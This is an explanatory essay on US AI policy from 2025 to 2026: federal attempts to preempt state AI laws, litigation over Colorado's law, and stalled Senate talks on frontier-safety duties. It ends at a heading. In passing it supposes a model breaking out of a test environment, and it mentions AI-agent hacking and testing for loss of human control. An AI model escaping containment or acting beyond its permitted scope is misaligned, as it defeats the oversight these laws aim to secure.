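In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority only if each provision affected federal spending or revenue, so its Republican leaders turned the ban into a funding condition. Under their version, states that regulated AI would have lost only their access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). The money would have gone through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

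Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the provision's main sponsor, and then backed out. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed removing the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed. Opposition to the provision was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the provision was certain to fail.

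Cantwell objected that the compromise gave technology companies a "brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation", according to IAPP, the privacy specialists' association. But she said the vote would let senators work on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She therefore opposed removing state protections before Congress had replaced them, not national rules as such.

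Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but negotiators left it out of the final text. The House passed the bill on December 10, and Trump signed his executive order the next day.

### Why an order cannot preempt a state law

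Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the "supreme Law of the Land", which state judges must follow even if state law conflicts. Agency regulations have the same effect if Congress gave the agency power to issue them, but a presidential directive that no statute authorizes does not.

The Supreme Court applied this principle to a presidential memorandum in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had found that the United States violated a treaty by not telling José Medellín and 50 other Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider the prisoners' cases. Texas refused because Medellín had raised the issue too late under state rules, and the Court sided with Texas 6–3. Bush was trying to comply with a treaty, which is much closer to a president's own powers than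 regulating software is.

The government could cite a 2003 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements President Clinton had made with Germany and other countries. Trump's order describes a race with foreign "adversaries" over AI, but it does not carry out an agreement with any foreign government.

The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for legislation and directs officials to "check the most onerous and excessive laws" until Congress acts, but it does not itself claim to preempt state laws. In its summary, *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen advised that state laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes.

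Executive Order 14365 gave these instructions:

| Who must act | Task | Statute cited | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | None | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Section 902(b) of Title 47, on its telecommunications agency | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | Section 1702(e)–(f) of Title 47, on BEAD | March 11, 2026 |
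| All departments and agencies | Decide whether other grants could carry a similar condition | None | None |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal deception law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission Act | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | None | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |

### What the litigation task force would have to prove

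The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. It needed no new statute, because the department often asks courts to strike down state laws. The order directs the task force to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy, but a judge cannot rule against a state on that basis. The department must show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

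The order suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws. That will often be difficult because there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. The administration's preference for light regulation has weakened this argument.

It also suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred from it that states may not unduly interfere with that trade, even when Congress has passed no law. A challenger usually has to show that a state law favours local businesses over outsiders, or that its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

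Many state laws affect business in other states, and this alone does not make them invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers in states like Iowa had to rebuild their barns or give up a large market. An AI developer that changes its practices nationwide to satisfy California is in a similar position. A challenge would be stronger against a state that tried to control a transaction with no real connection to that state.

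Anyone challenging a law under the First Amendment must first show that it restricts or compels speech. If the law restricts speech based on content, the state normally has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A requirement to disclose plain facts about a product is much easier to defend. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because those parts forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer's assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe might also count as an opinion, but the date on which the model broke out of a test environment would not.

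xAI has already tested this argument against a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. It asked for an injunction, lost and appealed, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, an article by the law firm Jenner & Block.

### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws would have no legal force of its own. Congress gave the department's telecommunications agency the job of advising on policy, and publishing an opinion about state laws is arguably part of that job. The main objection is that the order does not define "onerous". It measures state laws against the president's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation, which Congress has not enacted.

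The list still matters because other parts of the order depend on it. Until the department names the onerous laws, no state can lose broadband money for having such a law, and the communications commission's 90-day period does not begin. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported on April 24 that the department had neither completed nor announced the list, more than six weeks after it was due. It is unclear whether the department has finished it since.

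The broadband condition is the order's most direct leverage over states. BEAD is a $42 billion programme that Congress created in 2021, mainly to connect places with poor internet service. The administration found cheaper ways to do this, and the law firm Baker Botts cited an estimate that about $21 billion was left for other purposes. The order would deny any state with a listed law its share of this "non-deployment" money. After the March deadline, the law firm Proskauer noted that the department had not published the notice setting out this condition.

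Congress controls federal spending, so it must impose or authorise any condition on a grant. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, but it also described limits on such conditions. A condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to, must relate to the purpose of the money, and must not be coercive. In 2012 the Court found that a threat to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money, often more than a tenth of its budget, was coercive.

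Lack of clarity is probably a bigger problem for the broadband condition than coercion. States joined BEAD years before Trump signed the order, and nothing in the 2021 statute indicated that a law on algorithmic discrimination could cost them money. Coercion is less of a concern because the sums are smaller and most states have lived without them. The condition's connection to broadband is also weak, because a fibre-optic cable works the same whether or not the state regulates hiring software. To strengthen that connection, the order requires the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects.

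The government's best argument is that the statute lets the Commerce Department approve other uses of the money that further the programme's goals. This gives officials real discretion over what states buy, but that is much narrower than discretion over which unrelated laws states may pass. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and federal law may not allow much.

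The instruction on other grants raises the same problem on a larger scale. Agencies would decide whether they could require a state to have no conflicting AI law, or to promise not to enforce one while receiving the money. The statute behind each grant would have to give the agency that power. A state that sued would have an obvious precedent in the 2018 ruling against Trump's attempt to withhold grants from cities over immigration.

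### Asking two commissions for help

The order calls on the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that a state forces a developer to deceive users if it makes the developer adjust accurate results, for example to reduce differences between racial groups.

A conflict between the Federal Trade Commission Act and a state AI law is possible but would be unusual. A developer that adjusts a system's answers to comply with state law could usually avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing the adjustment. Many anti-bias laws require a company to test or explain a system without dictating its answers. The Act has no general preemption clause, and a policy statement binds nobody outside the agency. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether the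 Act and the state law conflict.

Axios found that the trade commission had also missed its March deadline. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported for Stateline, a state government news service, that the administration made a proposal in July aimed at ideology in state AI laws. The proposal mentioned a Colorado law that the state had already repealed.

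The Federal Communications Commission regulates communication by wire, radio and similar means, and an AI model's safety report does not seem to fall within that authority. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could not broadly preempt state rules on internet providers after the commission had decided that it lacked authority to impose such rules itself. The order only asks the commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a disclosure standard. If the commission adopted one, companies seeking to avoid state reporting laws would have to defend an unusually broad reading of the Communications Act of 1934.

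### The Colorado case

The task force's best-known target was Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024. It would have required developers, and businesses that used their systems for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued on April 9, 2026, two and a half months before the law was due to take effect. It made six constitutional claims, including some based on free speech and commerce, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

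The federal government joined the case on April 24. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes a complaint based on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits discrimination by states. The complaint did not rely on either ground named in the order, federal regulations or interstate commerce. A practical reason for choosing equal protection is that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as publicly important. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico cited that statute when he allowed the government to join, so the department's authority to intervene came from Congress and did not depend on the president's order.

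The Justice Department (2026) complained that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected racial groups or the sexes, and that it exempted discrimination meant to increase "diversity" or redress past discrimination. The exemption is easier to challenge, because the Supreme Court has become very hostile to racial preferences. The argument against the rule on unintentional differences would also count against federal employment law, which has long held companies liable for some practices that unintentionally disadvantage a racial group, and the government may not want that result.

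No judge has ruled on either argument. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI and the government to pause the case while state legislators considered changing the law. The magistrate judge's April 27 ruling, *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), barred the state from investigating or punishing violations of SB 24-205 or its replacement. The ban covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides whether to grant xAI a preliminary injunction.

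In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it requires transparency and documentation, and gives people certain rights, when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them. But xAI does not have to ask for its injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts the final version of the accompanying rules, which were still in draft in late October. In a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final version shortly before the new year. Companies will therefore have to follow the law for at least several weeks while the attorney general cannot punish them for breaking it.

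The administration can fairly claim that the Colorado law it disliked never took effect, but it is unclear how much the federal lawsuit contributed. The lawsuit added pressure, but the law was already losing support within the state. Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it in 2024, and xAI (2026) says in its own complaint that he, Weiser and other Colorado politicians asked legislators in May 2025 to delay it.

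Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August that the Justice Department had also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on technology that makes realistic nude images from photographs of clothed people. On September 4, a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it to sue. The judge did not consider whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The order's exemption for child-safety laws applies only to the bill that the order asks the president's advisers to draft. It does not restrict whom the task force may sue, although ZwillGen's summary described these laws as exempt from the order's preemption efforts.

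### The frontier-safety laws in California and New York

Neither lawsuit concerns the state laws that matter most for the safety of frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold Biden used. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

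New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order. The act has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is still law, and AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists its effective date as January 1, 2027. No court is known to have blocked either law. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

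Both laws could still become targets, because the order directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and both centre on disclosure. But they would be harder to attack than Colorado's original law because they do not regulate a model's output on race or any other subject, and they apply the same rules to developers wherever they are based. The institute, a conservative think tank that might be expected to sympathise with the administration, considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

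Trump's order has not stopped states from legislating. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that legislators had largely given up on broad AI laws, which governors often considered too hard on the industry, and were passing narrower ones. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) announced on December 1 that an industry association had found bipartisan interest in more state regulation.

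### Does Congress's refusal count against the president?

A state could argue that Congress considered preemption and rejected it twice, which puts the president in the weakest of Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* categories of presidential power. The government would answer that removing a clause from a bill does not change the law. Congress has never passed a statute protecting state AI laws from federal interference, whereas in *Youngstown* it had both rejected a seizure power and enacted other procedures.

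The government is probably right that Congress has been silent on preemption in general. Senators may have voted against the moratorium because it lasted too long, threatened child-safety laws, or came before federal rules, and courts are usually reluctant to guess which. But this silence does not help the president much. Even when Congress is silent, in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight," the president needs some power of his own, and the Constitution gives him none to cancel a state's regulation of private business. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court rejected President George W. Bush's stronger claim to override state law.

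The Senate's refusal matters more for broadband money because the Senate specifically removed a condition that would have kept BEAD money from states that regulated AI. Five months later, Trump ordered a very similar condition for the same programme. The government can point out that the Senate was voting on a new $500 million, while the order concerns money Congress had already provided. That distinction may keep the case out of the lowest category of presidential power, but it would be odd if the president had more freedom to attach the condition to the older and much larger sum.

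Congress's refusal to preempt state AI laws hardly matters to the lawsuits. When the Justice Department argues that a state law violates the Constitution, it is asking a judge to apply an existing rule, so it does not need Congress to have preempted the law.

### The case for one national standard

The administration has a good argument for a single set of rules. Developers generally sell the same model everywhere, so a strict state can in effect set policy for the whole country even though people elsewhere cannot vote for its legislators. Complying with fifty different sets of reporting forms and definitions would cost a start-up proportionately more than it would cost Google. States also lack the federal government's classified information about foreign hackers and weapons programmes, which a regulator would need to judge some of the worst risks.

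So far, the burden of conflicting state rules is more obvious for laws on hiring, lending and chatbots than for laws on frontier safety. California and New York exempt small developers from most of their frontier safety requirements, and a large company can use much of the same safety plan in both states. The administration's complaint about conflicting rules would be much stronger if ten more states each required a different test before release.

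But these are reasons for Congress to write a national standard. The order would weaken state laws before one exists. Preemption is valuable in negotiations because many legislators who want uniform rules are unwilling to give up state protections without getting something in return. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, proposed barring states from regulating AI development for three years and requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

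## Why have Congress and the White House not agreed on an AI safety statute?

The White House and the senators who negotiated over AI in 2026 wanted different laws. Trump's advisers mainly asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI, while the senators tried to write safety duties for the companies that build the most powerful models. A deal would have combined limits on state regulation with those duties. The main Senate talks stalled in late September without producing a public bill, and as of early December Congress has passed no general AI safety statute. Trump's opposition to new rules probably did more to prevent a deal than distrust did.

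### The March framework and the House draft

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws directed his advisers to recommend legislation. The resulting National Policy Framework, released in March 2026, was a short list of recommendations to Congress. It recommended overriding state laws that burden AI development but leaving states their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. It also favored relying on existing agencies and industry standards over creating a new federal AI regulator. On frontier models, it recommended little more than ensuring that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand them.

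This offered almost nothing to legislators worried about catastrophic risks. California's frontier-safety law was already in force, and Congress might have displaced it without enacting a federal equivalent.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a fairer exchange in a June draft, apparently the one known as the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks with information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By September, supporters were promoting the measure as the Frontier Act.

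The draft would have applied roughly California's existing requirements nationwide, so it would have changed little for developers already complying with them. It appealed to companies that wanted one set of rules and to members who wanted some federal duty. But a leading House Democrat undercut it within days, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise and much more sweeping regulation. House Democrats had also set up a panel to choose AI policies for the next Congress in case they won the majority, which gave them a reason to wait.

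### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already introduced a stricter bill in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of human control. The department has experience protecting dangerous information because it runs the national laboratories that maintain America's nuclear weapons.

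The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used for his reporting rule. Unlike the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which relied on publicity, it would bar developers from deploying these systems unless they took part in a government testing programme. A developer that broke this rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

On September 15, 2026, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. In the letter, which Axios obtained (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), they argued that recent hacking by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley said he was glad that the administration was already doing some informal testing, but he wanted to "put a little more process around it" to ensure it continued.

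### The Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune talks

The proposal with the best chance of passing came from Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Thune, as majority leader, controlled the Senate's schedule, and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department. They were building on an AI accountability bill by Thune and Klobuchar that the committee had approved in the previous Congress.

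In early September, public warnings from AI company employees gave the negotiators an opening for a bill. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned, partly because colleagues believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. On September 10, Gold wrote that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). By the next morning, she was reporting that the negotiators could not agree on how far to go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

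Two Reuters reports, based mainly on unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists, give the fullest account of the draft. According to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, it would have created a "duty of care", meaning that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added details of the Commerce Department's role. The scheme under discussion would have worked roughly like this:

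1. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
2. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the company's products.
3. The government could block the release of certain models that it considered unsafe.
4. The developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

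A duty of care is flexible because Congress would not need to list every test, and the standard could rise as developers learned to make models safer. But Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and under this draft the commerce secretary would have made the first decision in each case. In September 2026 the secretary was Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic the export-control letter in June.

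The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If the secretary could block a model before a court ruled, the developer might lose weeks of sales while it waited for a judge. If the government had to go to court first, it would need to show its evidence early, and a dangerous model might stay available during the case.

Trump undermined the talks on September 14. He called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. The next day Thune still favoured the bill but wondered "if it gets any traction", Roll Call reported.

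Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed at the end of the month that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties did not yet agree. He said any markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold, 2026).

### September 29 in the Senate

On September 29, while Trump was hosting technology executives before signing the Joint Commitment, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait* that Warner had first planned to make the request on September 24.

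Warner's bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would have set up an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described its main requirements for frontier developers:

- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release
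- put a safety plan in place
- report any safety or security incident within 30 days, with a shorter limit of 72 hours for imminent dangers to national security.

Under this bill, a developer that planned a release on November 15 would have had to give the board access by October 1, 45 days earlier. The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 has a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. Warner's deadline for reporting most incidents was longer than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours.

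Warner said he had "pared down" his request as far as possible and that every member he had talked to thought Congress needed to act. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey also spoke in favour, citing incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed.

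Cruz's objection blocked the request. He said that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

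Cruz's complaint about the procedure was reasonable. The bill did not yet have a number, and senators were being asked to create a powerful regulator without a committee vote or a chance to offer amendments. Warner must have expected an objection, since Cruz was working on a rival bill, but senators often make such requests to force an opponent to object in public. The exchange therefore shows Cruz's position but not how other senators would have voted.

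Trump was more comfortable letting the industry regulate itself. When reporters asked why technology leaders deserved that trust, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, promised only that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel".

Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). By then senators were leaving Washington and did not expect to return until after the election.

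### The midterms and the lame-duck session

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Early the next morning, with the count unfinished, they had 220 of the 435 House seats and 53 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Until then, the current Congress continues in a "lame-duck" session, with many members who have lost or are retiring.

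Cruz had left open the possibility of a markup this session, and Schatz had urged Congress to use the session. But Congress has many other things to do, including extending the Defense Production Act before it expires on December 11. The election also gave Democrats less reason to accept a weak bill in December if they will control both committees and the schedule in January, while Republicans who want preemption now have more reason to settle.

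Congress usually attaches measures that cannot pass alone to the annual defence bill. As of December 3, it was considering using the bill to tighten controls on AI chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). Such controls might slow Chinese developers, but they would not require American developers to do any testing. The article's title suggests that members were reluctant to act without the president, even on a subject where Congress has clear power to legislate.

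When the old Congress ends, its unfinished bills die and sponsors must reintroduce them. *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that incoming Democrats are preparing many new ones. The party argues that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026). Ted Lieu had already privately suggested that party leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House.

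But Democrats do not agree on what to pass. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI, though some Democrats dislike her bill's preemption clause. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and an obvious candidate to chair it, has her own framework for catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that she released it the same day a House Democrat circulated a draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

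### Who would control the off switch?

The White House and members of Congress do not trust each other to use power over AI as promised. Their distrust is clearest in disputes over who could stop a model.

Lieu, a California Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, both proposed a "kill switch" for AI systems but disagreed about who should control it. Lieu's bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Kennedy wanted companies to control the switch instead, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

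| Proposal | Who could stop or delay a model |
|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan | No one; the main duty is to publish a safety framework |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | The Energy Department could keep a developer off the market for refusing to take part in testing |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | The government, with a challenge in federal court |
| Warner | The Safety Board would get 45 days' access and could enforce its standards |
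| Lieu-Moran | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Kennedy | The company |

Cruz's objection on September 29 is the clearest evidence that members fear misuse of these powers, because he is a Republican and refused to give a Republican president's Commerce Department more authority. Other evidence includes the negotiators' plan to let companies go to court and Trahan's wish to put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "where the public can see it", instead of inside the national security agencies.

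The June letter to Anthropic and Judge Lin's August judgment that the government had illegally retaliated against the company gave members of Congress reason to fear how the same officials might use an explicit power to block models. Reports that CAISSI's staff were answering informally to the White House gave members another reason to doubt that technical findings would stay free of politics.

But Cruz may have had other motives. He led the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, so he might oppose a strong regulator whoever ran it. He may also have been thinking of a future Democratic president, who would inherit whatever powers Congress gave Trump.

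Some of the best evidence against the distrust explanation comes from Democrats. Warner, a frequent critic of the administration, proposed to put his safety board in Trump's Commerce Department three months after the June letter. Lieu's bill would have given a shutdown power to Trump's Department of Homeland Security. If Democrats' main worry had been that Trump would abuse new authority, it would have been strange to give it to these departments. The bills were unlikely to pass, and sponsors can be careless with the details of such bills. Still, both men seem to have worried more about a lack of rules than about who would enforce them.

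### Does the White House distrust Congress?

Trump has argued that he does not need a new law because he already has enough power and the AI industry can police itself. He has not argued that Congress would misuse its power over AI.

That position suits a president who wants discretion. A statute like the one in the Senate talks would have given the government a clearer power to block a model, but it would also have involved judges in the decision and required the secretary to apply a legal standard. The June letter to Anthropic had involved neither judges nor a legal standard. The White House might well have had less freedom under a new statute than under the old ones.

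The White House is open to some legislation. It asked Congress to preempt state laws and to define "Super Intelligence", and Trump's Joint Commitment said it might someday make sense to turn the companies' safety steps into law. But the White House has favoured laws that restrain states over laws that restrain developers or the executive. This is partly a policy preference and partly a defence of presidential power, which are hard to separate because both lead Trump to reject the same bills.

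### Branches or parties?

Distrust between Congress and the White House does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Republicans held the White House and both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026, and their leaders in Congress would probably have clashed with Trump over his powers if they had distrusted him. House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly agreed with him. Johnson called warnings about AI wiping out humanity overstated and said that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate".

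Senate Republicans were more independent. Thune and Cruz kept negotiating after Trump signalled his opposition, and Hawley wanted mandatory testing. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he thought regulation should start with the industry. But they disagreed with Trump about whether to regulate at all, and only Cruz's complaint about Commerce was plainly about how much power the executive should have.

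Distrust between the branches was more open in defence. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes public disagreements and frustrations between Congress and the Pentagon over the previous year. The defence bill usually passes anyway, because members who distrust the Pentagon still have to fund it, and they write their complaints into the bill. An AI safety bill has no deadline, so members who dislike its terms can let it fail.

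The parties needed each other because most Senate bills require 60 votes to get past a filibuster, a tactic for preventing a final vote. Republicans had 53 seats, so they needed seven Democrats. Distrust between the parties therefore mattered more in the Senate than distrust between the branches. On the early count, Democrats will have 53 seats from January and will need seven Republicans, and any bill they pass will go to a Republican president. To override his veto with every member voting, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 14 Republican senators and 70 Republican representatives.

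### Preemption as the price of a deal

Lawmakers disagreed about preempting state laws. Cruz would not accept a federal standard that left those laws in place, and Cantwell opposed overriding them if the federal standard was too weak. The preemption clause in the Obernolte-Trahan bill also put off some safety advocates and some Democrats.

This explanation accounts for the 2025 moratorium fight, the trouble with the House draft and much of the Senate standoff, which is more than distrust explains. A member of Congress could trust every official involved and still think that a requirement to publish a document did not justify three years without new state laws.

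But distrust makes a deal harder to reach. A preemption clause takes effect as soon as the law does, and a company can enforce it by asking a judge to dismiss a state's lawsuit. A federal duty of care would protect the public only if the commerce secretary chose to demand proof, send auditors and block unsafe models. If a Democrat agreed to give up part of California's law in exchange for that duty and the secretary then did nothing, the state protection would be gone and the federal one would go largely unenforced. This fear was realistic, since Trump had just called the danger a hoax.

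Companies would have had the opposite fear, that a secretary might enforce the same duty aggressively against a developer the president disliked and leave its competitors alone. Both fears concern how the executive would use its discretion, which is broad under a bill that centres on a vague word like "reasonable".

### Did the industry block a bill?

In September, some of the industry's leaders asked for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasted their increasingly urgent warnings with politicians' refusal to compromise in Washington. Trump found their requests suspicious and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

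Companies may have mixed motives. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), Wimbish and Dayen suggested that the real reason for talk of a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. A company that supports regulation in public may also fight over every definition in private, and at least one of the people who described the Senate draft to Reuters was a lobbyist involved in the negotiations.

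The industry also spent money on both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safety rules. This spending may have made some members cautious, but no public evidence shows that it changed the outcome of the September talks. Lobbying explains the emphasis on preemption, which many technology companies had sought for years, better than it explains the absence of any bill.

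### China and the calendar

Johnson warned that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China". That argument is stronger against Sanders's pause than against the other bills. A developer can report an accident within 30 days without slowing its research. Warner's 45 days of access could delay a release, which matters when companies release models every few months, but the developer could use the time for its own tests.

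Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, thought Congress could guard against the worst threats without harming America's position in the AI race. Warner, a leading Democrat, made much the same case in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Since both senators rejected the supposed conflict between safety and competition, it cannot explain why the Senate failed to agree, though it does help explain why Johnson and Trump were comfortable doing nothing.

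Lack of time was a more basic obstacle. When the Senate draft became public on September 11, the House was scheduled to be in session for one more week before the election, and the Senate for about three more. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before leaving. Kennedy thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and unlikely afterwards.

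Congress can act quickly in a crisis, and Solender noted that it had passed several large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. By September 2026 there had been warnings about AI and several hacking incidents, but no disaster that made members afraid to return home without passing a law. The negotiators must also have had serious disagreements over the bill's contents, because they failed to publish a draft even though introducing a bill takes almost no floor time.

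### Disagreement about the danger

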